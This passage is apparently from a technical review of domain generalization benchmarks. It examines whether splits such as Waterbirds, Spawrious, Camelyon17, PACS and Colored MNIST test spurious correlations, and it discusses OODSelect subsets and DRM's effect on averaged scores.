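| Unusual background | 77.3 | 95.0 |
| Half usual, half unusual, as in the test | 88.4 | 95.0 |

Under these assumptions, using the background lowers average test accuracy by 6.6 points. The split is well specified by both average and worst-group accuracy. But the audit found a strong positive linear relationship for average accuracy, so we would reject a split with the right kind of shift if we applied the criterion to the average.

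The line probably arises because networks differ much more in how well they recognize birds than in how much they rely on the background. A network that recognizes birds better does better both ID and OOD. Waterbirds on land, usually the worst group, also make up only about a ninth of the test photos. A ten-point drop in accuracy on them lowers the average by 1.1 points, which a 1.3-point gain on the other photos more than offsets.

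Worst-group accuracy avoids this problem, but it can fall for a reason unrelated to the background. Less than a quarter of the training photos show waterbirds, so a network that predicts "landbird" in uncertain cases can gain average accuracy in training while losing accuracy on waterbirds. Lynch and colleagues cite work by Idrissi and colleagues in which balancing the classes was enough to remove most of the difficulty of Waterbirds and CelebA. Class imbalance may therefore explain some of the weak or negative relation between ID accuracy and worst-group accuracy. It can't explain all of it if accuracy on waterbirds is much lower on land than on water, since the bias toward "landbird" applies to both backgrounds.

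The same concern applies to CivilComments, where most comments aren't toxic. A model that labels fewer comments toxic can improve its average accuracy while missing more of the toxic ones. To show that the identity mentioned in a comment is responsible for the errors, researchers would have to compare comments with the same label that mention different identities.

### Spawrious and its reversed backgrounds

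For Spawrious, Lynch and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures of bulldogs, dachshunds, Labradors and corgis in six places: beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow. Their prompts followed a template that specified the dog's fur, pose, location and time of day. A second model captioned each picture, and they discarded pictures whose captions didn't mention important words such as "dog". The full suite has about 152,000 images.

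In the three one-to-one settings, each breed has its own background during training. In the easy setting, 97% of the bulldogs in one training domain are in the desert and 3% are on a beach, while in the other training domain the shares are 87% and 13%. The other breeds also appear on the beach. In the test, every bulldog is on dirt, which was the Labradors' background in training, and every Labrador is in the desert.

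In the three many-to-many settings, each pair of breeds shares a pair of backgrounds. In the easy setting, bulldogs appear on dirt in one training domain and in the jungle in the other, while dachshunds appear in the jungle in the first and on dirt in the second. Labradors and corgis alternate between snow and beach in the same way. In the test, the two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds. A dirt background therefore means the dog is a bulldog or dachshund in training, but a labrador or corgi in the test.

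The table uses bulldogs as the example in all six settings, but the accuracies are for all four breeds, using ERM with a pretrained ResNet-18. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Setting | Bulldogs in training | Bulldogs in the test | ERM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | desert, some on beach | dirt | 72.2 |
| One-to-one, medium | mountain, some in desert | jungle | 69.9 |
| One-to-one, hard | jungle, some on beach | mountain | 65.7 |
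| Many-to-many, easy | dirt or jungle | snow or beach | 72.5 |
| Many-to-many, medium | desert or mountain | dirt or jungle | 51.4 |
| Many-to-many, hard | beach or snow | desert or mountain | 47.0 |

Lynch and colleagues assigned the difficulty labels by trying random combinations of breeds and backgrounds and sorting them by how well ERM did. They offer no theoretical explanation for the differences. The one-to-one medium setting has a gap in its design, because its test images show corgis in snow, which never appears in its training data. The corgis' background is therefore unfamiliar, while the other three breeds have misleading ones.

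The design of these settings makes them strong candidates for well-specified splits. In the one-to-one easy training data, the desert appears only behind bulldogs. If a dog's appearance leaves even a little doubt about its breed, the ideal training predictor will always answer "bulldog" in the desert. It will then get every Labrador in the test wrong, and the same happens to the other three breeds, so its accuracy is zero. ERM reaches 72.2%, so the trained network relies on the dog far more than this ideal predictor would.

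CORAL scored 83.9% in this setting, 11.7 points above ERM. The gain likely comes from relying less on the background. If so, a network that ignored the background would also beat ERM, which is the practical version of the condition for a well-specified split. This would answer the objection that the split falls outside the definition because the breed is obvious in nearly every picture, making the background redundant.

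The audit nevertheless found a strong positive line in most of the Spawrious settings. Lynch and colleagues had found none, but their models covered too narrow a range of ID accuracy. The strong lines fit the earlier example in which models differ in general quality but weight the two cues equally. We know in advance whether Spawrious is misspecified, and for most settings, inferring this from the line gives the wrong answer. This is a serious problem for using a line as proof of misspecification in PACS or Terra Incognita, where we don't know the answer.

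In the one-to-one settings, the best classifier based on the background is the same in both training domains, so IRM's penalty doesn't discourage using the background. Every dog in the desert is a bulldog in both domains, and all four breeds appear equally often on the beach in both. Only the number of dogs in each place changes. IRM scored slightly below ERM in all three settings. CORAL compares how often features occur, which does differ between the domains, and it scored above ERM in all three. Lynch and colleagues intended the change from 97% to 87% to signal that the correlation is spurious, but an algorithm that looks only for changes in the mix of breeds on each background can't detect it.

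### Covid-CXR and natural interventions

Covid-CXR is a dataset of chest X-rays in which the pandemic, rather than a benchmark designer, caused the shift. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for such "natural interventions", events that change how the data are generated. Such an event is useful if it changes the link between the label and some incidental feature but doesn't change the signs of disease.

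Portable X-ray machines could produce such a change. Suppose hospitals normally use them for patients too ill to leave their beds, so a bedside X-ray suggests a serious finding. During a pandemic, a hospital may also use them for infectious patients with mild symptoms, to keep those patients out of shared rooms. If 80% of bedside X-rays show a serious finding before the pandemic and 30% do during it, a model that relies on the look of bedside X-rays will do worse during the pandemic, even though a fractured rib looks the same in both periods.

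The audit found a weak or negative relation on some Covid-CXR splits but not all. A pandemic affects hospitals differently, so the result for one choice of training and test domains may not hold for another.

The linear relation can hold even when medical images come from a new hospital. In the follow-up, Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four other chest X-ray collections, CheXpert, ChestXray8, PadChest and VinDr-CXR, to tell whether an X-ray shows any abnormality. When they tested the models on a fifth collection, MIMIC-CXR, R was still 0.85, even though the hospitals, scanners, patients and labeling guidelines all differed. This makes it more plausible that the pandemic caused the weak relation in Covid-CXR.

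It's harder to say which effect of the pandemic was responsible. A new disease changes how common each diagnosis is, which patients get an X-ray, and what sick lungs look like. Any of these could weaken a line without changing a spurious correlation. The case would be stronger if someone identified a feature, such as the type of machine, and showed that its link with the label had changed. Anyone who finds a natural intervention has to check for such a change, which the builder of a dataset like Waterbirds knows about from the start.

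### Camelyon17 and the effect of the random seed

The tissue slides in Camelyon17 are the hardest case to interpret. Miller and colleagues found no clear line there, which would make the dataset a candidate for a well-specified test by the audit's criterion. But ERM's OOD accuracy there has a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

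Random variation of this size can hide a line completely. Near 70% accuracy, 6.4 points is about 0.185 on the probit scale. Suppose OOD accuracy would lie exactly on a line with slope 1 if it weren't for the seed, and let s be the standard deviation of the models' transformed ID accuracies. The expected correlation is then

R = s / √(s² + 0.185²)

The result depends on how different the models in the sample are.

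| Range of ID accuracy in the sample (%) | s | Expected R |
|---|---|---|
| 94 to 96 | 0.057 | 0.29 |
| 93 to 97 | 0.117 | 0.53 |
| 80 to 97 | 0.300 | 0.85 |

These figures assume that the models are spread evenly over each range on the probit scale. If all the models are good, the measured correlation can fall just below the 0.3 threshold even when the underlying relation is perfect and there is no spurious correlation. Adding some poor models raises the measured correlation to 0.85, although the seed has as large an effect as before. A weak linear relation on Camelyon17 is therefore poor evidence of a spurious correlation, and a strong one is less informative than it looks if the sample includes very poor models.

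But the seed can't explain all of the variation. Miller and colleagues averaged over ten runs, which would reduce 0.185 to about 0.06, far too little to account for the spread that remained. They suspected repetitive test images, which would affect every run alike, so averaging would not remove their effect.

Spurious features could also cause the differences between seeds. Suppose cell shape and stain darkness both predict the label well at the training hospitals, and the seed determines which one a network relies on more. All the networks will have similar ID accuracy, but those that rely more on darkness will do worse at a hospital with a heavier stain. In that case, "noise" and "spurious correlation" describe the same variation. The falling patterns within single Camelyon17 networks during training support this explanation, because random variation alone would be as likely to raise OOD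 accuracy as to lower it.

Retesting the same networks on stain-corrected test images could tell the explanations apart. If networks with different seeds then agreed, the stain would account for much of the variation. If they still disagreed, the cause would have to be something else, such as the small number of independent slides.

Even the claim that Camelyon17 has no line depends on which hospital is tested. Salaudeen and colleagues tested 944 models on two hospitals separately and report accuracy on the line for the complete set of images at both. Their test sets have 129,838 and 146,722 patches, while the official WILDS test hospital has 85,054, so neither can be the hospital on which ERM scored 70.3%. Their models also range from small older networks to large recent ones, which raises the correlation for the reason given above. Their result is therefore compatible with the finding of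 no line, and neither result is enough to judge Camelyon17 as a whole.

### Why one training domain can give a different pattern

Wenzel and colleagues found a vertical pattern for PACS and no clear trend for Terra Incognita, whereas the audit found strong linear trends for both. The two teams measured different splits, and in each dataset one team trained on a domain that the other used for testing.

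For PACS, Wenzel and colleagues trained on sketches and tested on photos, while the follow-up trains on photos, paintings and cartoons and tests on sketches. Training only on sketches doesn't teach a network how to handle color or detailed backgrounds. Many different networks can therefore recognize sketches equally well but perform very differently on photos, which produces a vertical pattern. A network trained on three styles has to learn cues that work in all three, and these are more likely to work on sketches too.

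For Terra Incognita, Wenzel and colleagues trained on camera location 46 and tested on location 38. The follow-up trained on locations 38, 43 and 100 and tested on 46. A model can use the background to distinguish species only when the training data come from several locations, so combining domains may introduce a spurious correlation as well as weaken one. A split with more training domains is therefore not necessarily less affected by spurious correlations.

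The choice of models probably contributed too. Wenzel and colleagues used only pretrained networks, most of which have high ID accuracy, while the follow-up also includes networks trained from scratch. As the Camelyon17 calculation shows, a wider range of ID accuracy makes the same relation look more linear. Measuring how much of the disagreement comes from the models would require running the same set of models on both kinds of split.

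### Datasets without a result

The audit results in the table cover five of the 17 datasets in DomainBed and WILDS: Colored MNIST, PACS and Terra Incognita from DomainBed, and FMoW and CivilComments from WILDS. The follow-up adds Camelyon17 and VLCS, with one VLCS photo collection held out for testing. It reports accuracy on the line for VLCS as well, using 4,200 models.

The audit does not cover three of DomainBed's datasets, Rotated MNIST, Office-Home and DomainNet. Rotated MNIST hardly needs an audit, because every digit in a domain is rotated by the same angle. The angle can't help a model tell a 3 from an 8, so there is no spurious correlation. The domains in Office-Home and DomainNet are mostly styles of picture, as in PACS, but DomainNet has 345 classes, which may not be equally common in every style.

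The table and the follow-up leave out seven WILDS datasets: iWildCam, RxRx1, OGB-MolPCBA, GlobalWheat, PovertyMap, Amazon and Py150. The claim that "most" benchmarks are misspecified therefore covers only the datasets that Salaudeen and colleagues audited, and can't be assumed to hold for all of WILDS. Some of the missing datasets don't fit the method as it stands. PovertyMap models, for example, predict a number rather than a class, so they have no accuracy to put through a probit transform. Auditing PovertyMap would require a version of the well-specified condition for prediction error and a reason to expect a linear relationship on that scale.

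## Whether harmful spurious correlations are rare in natural data or hidden by averaging

The audit treats a split as faulty if a model can use a spurious feature there without losing accuracy. But such splits might be typical of natural data. If chest tubes accompany collapsed lungs at nearly every hospital that will use the model, a model that ignores the tubes will make more mistakes there. A benchmark that favored such a model would reward robustness that few users need. On this view, ERM's good results on DomainBed and WILDS reflect how well it works in practice.

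WILDS supports the view that harmful spurious correlations are rare in natural data. Because Koh and colleagues included only shifts that cause a substantial drop in accuracy, the suite should contain more harmful spurious correlations than an unselected sample of shifts would. If using every feature hurts ERM on few of its datasets, harmful cases are probably even less common elsewhere. In the clearest tests, Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and Spawrious, researchers set up the correlation themselves. Salaudeen and colleagues connect the work of Wenzel and colleagues with a related position, that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds in aggregate.

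### Sixteen tasks on which using every feature was best

IRM and several similar algorithms build on the idea that causes are more stable than other correlations. Suppose an outcome Y arises from its causes by the same process everywhere, and the dataset includes all of those causes. The predictor that uses only the causes then has the lowest worst-case loss:

θ_causal = argmin_θ sup_Q E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(X))]

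Here Q ranges over every distribution that can be produced by setting the features X to arbitrary values without changing how Y arises from them. Data from a new hospital represent only one such Q, often a mild shift, so a predictor that uses every feature may still do better there.

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested whether this protection helps on real data. They used 16 classification tasks on tabular data covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they sorted the features by their causal relation to the outcome, using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. Of the 25 features in the diabetes task, four are causal: sex, education, former smoking and marital status. Another 13, such as obesity and diet, may influence diabetes but may also change because of it. Nastl and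 Hardt call these and the first four "arguably causal". Six features, such as blood pressure, are anti-causal, meaning that diabetes affects them.

They then trained many kinds of model on each set of features, from boosted decision trees to neural networks, and picked the best by ID validation accuracy. The main results rest on 42,000 models:

- Models with all features had the highest ID and OOD accuracy on all 16 tasks, within the margin of error.
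- Their accuracy also fell significantly less from ID to OOD on seven tasks. Causal features had the smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where the model just gave the majority answer.
- Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones raised OOD accuracy on all five tasks that had such features.
- On the eight tasks with enough domains to run them, IRM and four related algorithms never improved on ordinary models trained with the arguably causal features.

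Nastl and Hardt argue that real tabular data rarely meet the assumptions of the theory, which they don't dispute, and that it is now up to proponents of causal methods to find real benchmarks where those methods succeed. They suggest looking at two tasks, predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system.

This is good evidence for the rival view, but a different comparison defines a well-specified split. f_dg may use any feature with a stable relation to the label, whether or not it is a cause. In an X-ray, the disease causes both the lung's appearance and the tube, so a rule that admits only causes would exclude both. The causal sets are also very small. For hospital mortality, Nastl and Hardt compare a causal set of 5 features with a set of 7,491. On seven tasks, the causal predictor did little more than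 give the most common answer, and a predictor with so little information would do worse in almost any setting.

One of Nastl and Hardt's robustness checks comes closer to testing the definition. They drew 500 random subsets of the features for each task, and only a few significantly outperformed the full set OOD. All of these were on ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student answers a question correctly, and each left out the skill that the question tests. A random subset usually drops useful features along with any harmful one, so this check would miss small harms, but it should detect a feature that does severe damage. The one feature it detected almost certainly causally influences the outcome, and Nastl and Hardt can't explain why leaving it out helps.

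### Causes that shift more than other features

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that many of the features Nastl and Hardt call causal weren't stable. For the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and all-features predictors, they looked at Nastl and Hardt's own estimates of how much each feature's relation to the outcome shifts. The shifts are large for place of birth and race in the income task, and for age and cognitive and vision difficulties in the public health coverage task, although Nastl and Hardt classify all of these features as causal. Many non-causal features show almost no shift.

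Machlanski and colleagues give two possible explanations, that the causal labels are wrong or that unmeasured factors influence the outcome and differ between domains. The theory guarantees stability only when the model has access to all the causes, which is rarely possible with survey data.

They also ran a simulation with one causal feature x and several non-causal features r:

y = a·x + s·bᵀr + noise

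In training, s = 1. With s = 1 in the test as well, linear regression on all features beat regression on x alone. With s = −1, regression on x alone won. They tested only these two values, but we can work out where the advantage changes hands. Let V be the variance of bᵀr, and suppose that r has mean zero and is unrelated to x. With plenty of training data, the mean squared errors in the test are

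all features: 1 + (1 − s)²·V

x alone: 1 + s²·V

Using r hurts only if s is below ½, however large V is, so the relation has to lose more than half of its strength, as in the Gaussian classification example. Machlanski and colleagues also say that a small shift may not cancel the advantage of a spurious feature.

They defend causal theory in their reply, but they accept most of what the rival view requires, namely that the non-causal features in these datasets were stable and that using them helped. A suite built from those tasks would represent the applications accurately but couldn't test resistance to spurious correlations.

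### Changed relations that leave the best answer unchanged

Nastl and Hardt offer a simple explanation for their result. Suppose every combination of features occurs in every domain, and domains differ only in how common each combination is. Then the classifier with the fewest errors in one domain also has the fewest errors in every other domain, so it makes sense to approximate that classifier using all the available features.

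Relations between features and labels do change in tabular data, however. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations. The most common were Y|X-shifts, in which the probability of the label given the features changes. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks focused implicitly on covariate shifts, where only the mix of features changes, and that findings about algorithms may not carry over from one kind of shift to the other. They built WhyShift, a collection of real-world shifts, to make the kind of shift explicit. They also developed a way to find the regions of the data where the relation between features and labels changes most.

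These findings are compatible with Nastl and Hardt's, despite the apparent contradiction. Suppose 80% of people with a certain age, education and occupation earn more than a threshold in one state, and 60% do in another. If a classifier predicts "above" for this group, its accuracy on the group is 20 percentage points lower in the second state. But "above" is still the best prediction there, and dropping a feature wouldn't recover any of the loss. A Y|X-shift makes a feature harmful only if it changes which prediction is best for enough people. So we can't use the frequency of Y|X-shifts to determine how many splits are well specified.

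A later version of the paper, retitled *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, adds that robust algorithms do no better than ordinary ones, although their performance varies a lot with the type of shift. It also examines distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model for the worst distribution within some distance of the training data. The choice of model class and hyperparameters mattered more than the set of distributions considered or how far they could be from the training data. These findings weaken the explanation that robust algorithms only match ERM because benchmarks contain no changed relations.

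### How OODSelect searches the test set

All of these comparisons use average accuracy over a test domain, which can rise even as accuracy falls for some patients. Suppose three models have ID accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%. At hospital C, they match their ID accuracies on four fifths of the X-rays. On the remaining fifth, where the tube misleads them, their accuracies are 50%, 40% and 30%. Their overall accuracies at C are then 66%, 72% and 78%, so the models with higher ID accuracy also have higher average accuracy at C, even though they do worse on a fifth of the images.

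In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen and colleagues look for such groups without knowing in advance what defines them. Their method, OODSelect, starts with a table Z that has one row per model and one column per test example. The entry Z_ij is 1 if model i gets example j right and 0 otherwise. A vector s marks the selected examples with 1 and the others with 0. If S examples are selected, the accuracy of model i on them is

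acc_s(i) = (1/S)·Σ_j s_j·Z_ij

For a fixed S, OODSelect looks for the selection with the lowest correlation across models between ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples, after the probit transform:

minimize corr(Φ⁻¹(acc_ID), Φ⁻¹(acc_s)) subject to Σ_j s_j = S

No computer could try every selection. The number of ways to choose 1,000 of the 6,122 test photos in Terra Incognita has more than a thousand digits. Adding one example at a time isn't reliable either, because the effect of an example depends on which others are already in the selection. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore let each s_j take any value between 0 and 1 and replace the fixed size with a penalty:

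minimize corr(Φ⁻¹(acc_ID), Φ⁻¹(acc_s)) + λ·(S − Σ_j s_j)²

Gradient descent can then adjust all the values together. It finds a good selection but not necessarily the best one.

A search over so many selections could easily exploit chance differences between models. To prevent this, Salaudeen and colleagues use 60% of the models to choose the examples, 20% to tune the search, and the remaining 20% to compute the correlation they report.

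### Subsets on which better models do worse

The table gives the largest subset for which the correlation R on the separate test models was −0.3 or lower, the threshold for accuracy on the inverse line. The last column gives the rank correlation on the same subset.

| Dataset (test domain) | Full test set | R, full set | Subset | R, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
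| CivilComments (one demographic split) | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17 (hospital 5) | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (LabelMe) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17 (hospital 4) | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (location 46) | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

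Smaller subsets often have stronger negative correlations. R reaches −0.99 for 30,000 of the chest X-rays and −0.77 for 1,000 of the Terra Incognita photos.

Some numbers in the paper are inconsistent. For the 55,000 X-rays, a plot shows −0.60, but the detailed results give −0.46. For PACS, the text gives −0.33 for 8% of the sketches, but the detailed results give that value for 100 sketches, or 3%. The table uses the detailed results.

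Salaudeen and colleagues claim that rank correlation leaves their conclusions unchanged. This is true for the X-rays and the comments, but the rank correlation is positive for PACS and for hospital 5 of Camelyon17, so a few outlying models probably produce the falling line in those two cases. They concede that the PACS selection may be too small and noisy to be informative. Even without those two cases, the result is substantial, because models that did better on the training hospitals did worse on tens of thousands of X-rays from a real hospital.

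### What the controls rule out

Random subsets keep the positive relation. For the X-rays, R stays between 0.84 and 0.86 for random subsets of 5,000 or more, so using fewer images doesn't explain the reversal. Unfamiliar images don't explain it either. Salaudeen and colleagues selected the OOD images farthest from the training images according to CLIP, a network that represents images and text as lists of numbers, and usually still found positive correlations, such as 0.52 for ten PACS sketches.

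The models used to choose the examples might resemble the test models too closely, since a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152 tend to make similar mistakes. In another control, Salaudeen and colleagues therefore used each model family, such as ResNets, for either selection or testing, but not both. This changed the strength of the correlation but not its sign. The example they show is again the chest X-rays, which have the strongest effect of all the datasets, so it is unclear how well the weaker results would hold under this control.

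The control for difficulty selects the images that models most often get wrong. MIT LIDS, in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, presents it as the safeguard against confusing hard images with spurious correlations, and Salaudeen and colleagues describe the resulting correlations as near zero. For the 1,000 hardest X-rays, R is exactly 0.00, as would happen if no model got any of them right, but it falls to −0.44 for the hardest 7,500. For the hardest 2,500 patches from hospital 5, R is −0.48 and the rank correlation is −0.74, lower than for OODSelect's own selection of that size. Difficulty alone can produce a negative correlation in some of these datasets.

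### A falling line without any shift

Among separate test models of the same kinds, those with higher ID accuracy also do worse on the selected examples, so the pattern is a real property of those examples. Salaudeen and colleagues regard a large subset of such examples as evidence of hidden structure or spurious shortcuts, but an invented example shows that one can appear without either.

Suppose training and test data come from the same distribution. The label y is +1 or −1, and the only feature, x, equals y plus Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The best model predicts the sign of x and gets 84.1% of examples right. In the other 15.9%, x has the wrong sign, as when a collapsed lung looks healthy because the collapse is so small. Weaker models add their own random noise to x, so they sometimes get these misleading examples right by luck.

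The subset in the last column of the table consists of all the misleading images and the clearest 31% of test images, those with y·x above 1.5. It makes up 47% of the test set.

| Model's own noise (standard deviation) | All images (%) | Misleading images (%) | Subset of 47% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1 | 0.0 | 66.0 |
| 0.5 | 81.4 | 21.7 | 73.4 |
| 1 | 76.0 | 31.9 | 75.2 |

Models that do better overall do worse on almost half of the test set. This happens without any distribution shift, spurious feature or wrong label. New models with other amounts of noise in this range would follow the same pattern, so testing on separate models wouldn't reveal the problem.

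The example also shows why the size of a subset is a poor guide to how many images are affected. Nearly every model gets the clearest images right, so adding them to the subset makes it larger without changing the direction of the line. The 55,000 X-rays may likewise include many on which all the models do equally well.

Ambiguity would affect some datasets more than others. In a task with two classes, a poor model is right about half the time by chance, so it can easily beat a good model on misleading images. With the seven classes of PACS, a random guess is right only 14% of the time, and people rarely disagree about whether a sketch shows a giraffe. The results fit this pattern, since the largest subset comes from the chest X-rays, followed by the toxic comments and one of the tissue hospitals, all two-class tasks with debatable labels, and PACS has by far the smallest. Spurious correlations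 could produce the same order if they are more common in medical data, so the order doesn't show which explanation is right.

Running OODSelect on held-out images from the training hospitals would help to show whether a shift between hospitals explains the subsets. If it found equally large subsets there, the shift couldn't be the explanation. Salaudeen and colleagues don't report such a run.

### Wrong labels and different labeling rules

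A mislabeled image reverses the score directly. If a model recognizes 90% of X-rays correctly in a two-class task, it will appear to get only 10% of the mislabeled ones right. A model that recognizes 70% will appear to get 30% right. OODSelect looks for exactly this pattern, so it would tend to pick out mislabeled test images. (Sanyal and colleagues studied wrong labels in the training data, which can break the line in a different way.)

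The only reply to this objection in the paper or its appendix is a control that selects the most misclassified images, and it isn't enough. That control tends to select images that weak models also get wrong, whereas OODSelect tends to select images that weak models happen to get right, and many mislabeled images will be among them. Radiologists could check this directly by relabeling a sample of the X-rays OODSelect picks and a sample of the rest, without knowing which is which.

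Random labeling errors probably can't explain everything, though. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models zero-shot, without training them on the datasets. The models' ID accuracy correlated positively with their accuracy on the selected images in every dataset: 0.62 for VLCS, 0.78 for PACS, 0.84 for Terra Incognita, 0.94 for the X-rays and 1.00 for Camelyon17. If the selected images were mostly mislabeled, or mostly misleading in themselves, vision-language models with higher ID accuracy should do worse on them too.

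For the everyday photos in VLCS and Terra Incognita, this counts against mislabeling as the main cause. It suggests that the other models learned something from the training domains that misleads them on the selected images, as a spurious correlation would. The result is harder to interpret for the medical images, because a general-purpose model may be close to guessing on them, and models that differ mainly in how often they answer "tumor" can also produce a high correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking the result as evidence that vision-language models are robust. Both sets of images may be unfamiliar to these models, or the models may have seen both in training.

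The zero-shot result also doesn't rule out differences in labeling rules, since the five X-ray collections used different guidelines. Suppose the training hospitals count a healed rib fracture as a finding and the test hospital doesn't. The models that learned the training rule best will then make the most "mistakes" on healed fractures, while a model that never learned the rule won't show this pattern. The pattern would come from a change in the relation between image and label, without any spurious feature.

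### What the selected examples have in common

If a spurious correlation is responsible, the selected images should share something that misleads the models. Salaudeen and colleagues first checked whether independently selected subsets of different sizes contain the same images. They divided the number of images in both subsets by the number in at least one, then rescaled the result so that 0 means no more overlap than random selections and 1 means that each smaller subset lies entirely within the next larger one. For every dataset, the subsets overlapped more than random selections would, but this would also happen if the search were finding ambiguous or mislabeled images.

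About the same share of images are labeled "No Finding" in the subset (39%) as in the full test set (38%), so the subset doesn't just contain more of one class. A category of pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, rises from 61% of the full test set to 68% of the subset. The two sets also differ significantly in patients' sex and race and in the presence of support devices. With tens of thousands of images, however, even small differences are statistically significant.

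Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that models that improved overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions. Their comparison shows only that such patients are more common in the subset, so the models could have failed on other patients in it. A more informative test would check whether accuracy on all patients with pleural conditions, in the subset or not, falls as ID accuracy rises. The same test for support devices, with the diagnosis held fixed, would come close to answering the question about chest tubes.

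In the Terra Incognita photos, the selected bobcats tend to be partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the excluded ones are often centered and in daylight. Salaudeen and colleagues take daylight as an example of a spurious cue. A hidden animal is also harder to identify. Salaudeen and colleagues then had language and vision models describe what distinguishes the selected images. The descriptions include "extreme weather conditions" for the PACS sketches and "x-ray or radiographic" for the photos in VLCS. They acknowledge that this approach isn't reliable and that some cues may have no description, since networks can predict a patient's race from an X-ray using features that people can't see.

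No experiment in the paper holds out both models and examples. Researchers could select a subset from half of the test images, train a classifier to recognize images in that subset, and apply it to the other half. If better models also did worse on the images the classifier picked out, the subset would represent a kind of image that a hospital could watch for. Without such a test, we don't know whether a hospital could identify new patients who belong to the subset.

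One published version of the abstract of Salaudeen and colleagues' paper says that accuracy on the line is "often" an artifact of pooling different examples. The version on the NeurIPS page says only that it "can be", and the evidence supports this weaker wording.

The rival view also has a gap, because it counts a correlation as harmless if using it raises average accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of historical associations between gender and occupation. If these hold in both the training and the test data, a recommendation system that relies on them will do well on average but fail people whose jobs are unusual for their gender. Harmful spurious correlations can therefore be common within domains even when they are rare across whole domains. CivilComments is the best example in the two suites, since Koh and colleagues fixed its groups before they looked at any model's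 errors, and researchers can assign a newly labeled comment to its group without using a model.

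## What this means for comparing algorithms

Averaging over datasets can hide a strong result on one split. DomainBed gives each algorithm a score for every dataset and then one overall score, but only one of its 31 splits has been confirmed by calculation to be well specified. An algorithm can score close to the maximum possible on that split and gain only a few points overall.

### A gain of 60 points that shrinks to 3

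*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called DRM, which balances the training data so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

DRM first trains a network to predict an image's domain from the image and its label. In Colored MNIST with the reversed domain held out, an image whose color disagrees with its label is twice as likely to come from the 80% domain as from the 90% one, so color helps to identify the domain. Shape doesn't help, because its relation to the label is the same in both domains. The network therefore learns to represent color.

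DRM then pairs each training image with the differently labeled image whose representation in this network is most similar. For example, it pairs a red digit with a red digit that has the other label. Color now agrees with the label in about half of the images, so ERM gains little from using it.

| Test data | ERM (%) | DRM (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 10% agreement (reversed) | 10.0 | 69.7 | +59.7 |
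| Colored MNIST, 80% agreement | 72.9 | 72.4 | −0.5 |
| Colored MNIST, 90% agreement | 71.7 | 71.4 | −0.3 |
| Colored MNIST, average | 51.5 | 71.2 | +19.7 |
| Other six DomainBed datasets, average | 69.1 | 69.2 | +0.1 |
| All seven datasets, average | 66.6 | 69.5 | +2.9 |

The reversed domain is one of three domains in one of seven datasets, so it counts for 1/21 of the overall average. A gain of almost 60 points on that domain therefore raises the overall average by 2.9 points.

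SWAD works very differently from DRM but could reach nearly the same average. It looks for solutions where small changes to the network's weights barely affect the loss. On the five of the seven datasets for which it has published results, SWAD averages 66.9%, compared with 63.3% for ERM and 63.5% for DRM. If it only matched ERM on the remaining two, the MNIST datasets, its overall average would be 69.1%, within half a point of DRM's. A reader couldn't tell from those two overall averages which method to use against a reversed correlation.

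The average can even rank a less robust method higher. A method with DRM's gain on Colored MNIST would fall behind ERM overall if it lost 3.4 points on each of the other six datasets. We'd expect such losses from a method that ignores a spurious feature where the splits of those datasets are misspecified.

Li and colleagues built four more datasets in the same way, with two training correlations of similar strength and a reversed one in the test. In one, a network predicts whether a celebrity is smiling, and wearing a necktie is the spurious feature. ERM scores 21.1% on the reversed domain and DRM scores 59.9%, but DRM's average over the three domains is only 12.7 points higher than ERM's. The photos are real, but the correlation comes from how Li and colleagues sampled them.

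### Why ID accuracy is a poor guide to the right model

The comparison above changes both the algorithm and the rule for selecting models. The ERM figures come from DomainBed's training-domain validation, while Li and colleagues selected DRM's models on a validation set that they had balanced in the same way as the training data. Their rule uses no data from the test domain.

The choice of rule matters a lot on Colored MNIST, as we can see by comparing an ideal model that uses only color with one that uses only shape.

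| Model | Held-out data from the training domains (%) | Balanced validation set (%) | Reversed test domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color only | 85 | 50 | 10 |
| Shape only | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Training-domain validation picks the color model by a margin of ten points, which is why it left IRM's penalty ineffective in DomainBed.

Li and colleagues tested how much the rule matters by changing first the validation set alone, then both the validation and training sets. The table gives accuracies on the reversed domain.

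| Algorithm | Training-domain validation (%) | Balanced validation (%) | Balanced validation and training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0 | 30.7 | 69.7 |
| CORAL | 9.9 | 33.2 | 68.0 |
| IRM | 10.2 | 40.1 | 67.6 |
| VREx | 10.2 | 49.9 | 68.3 |

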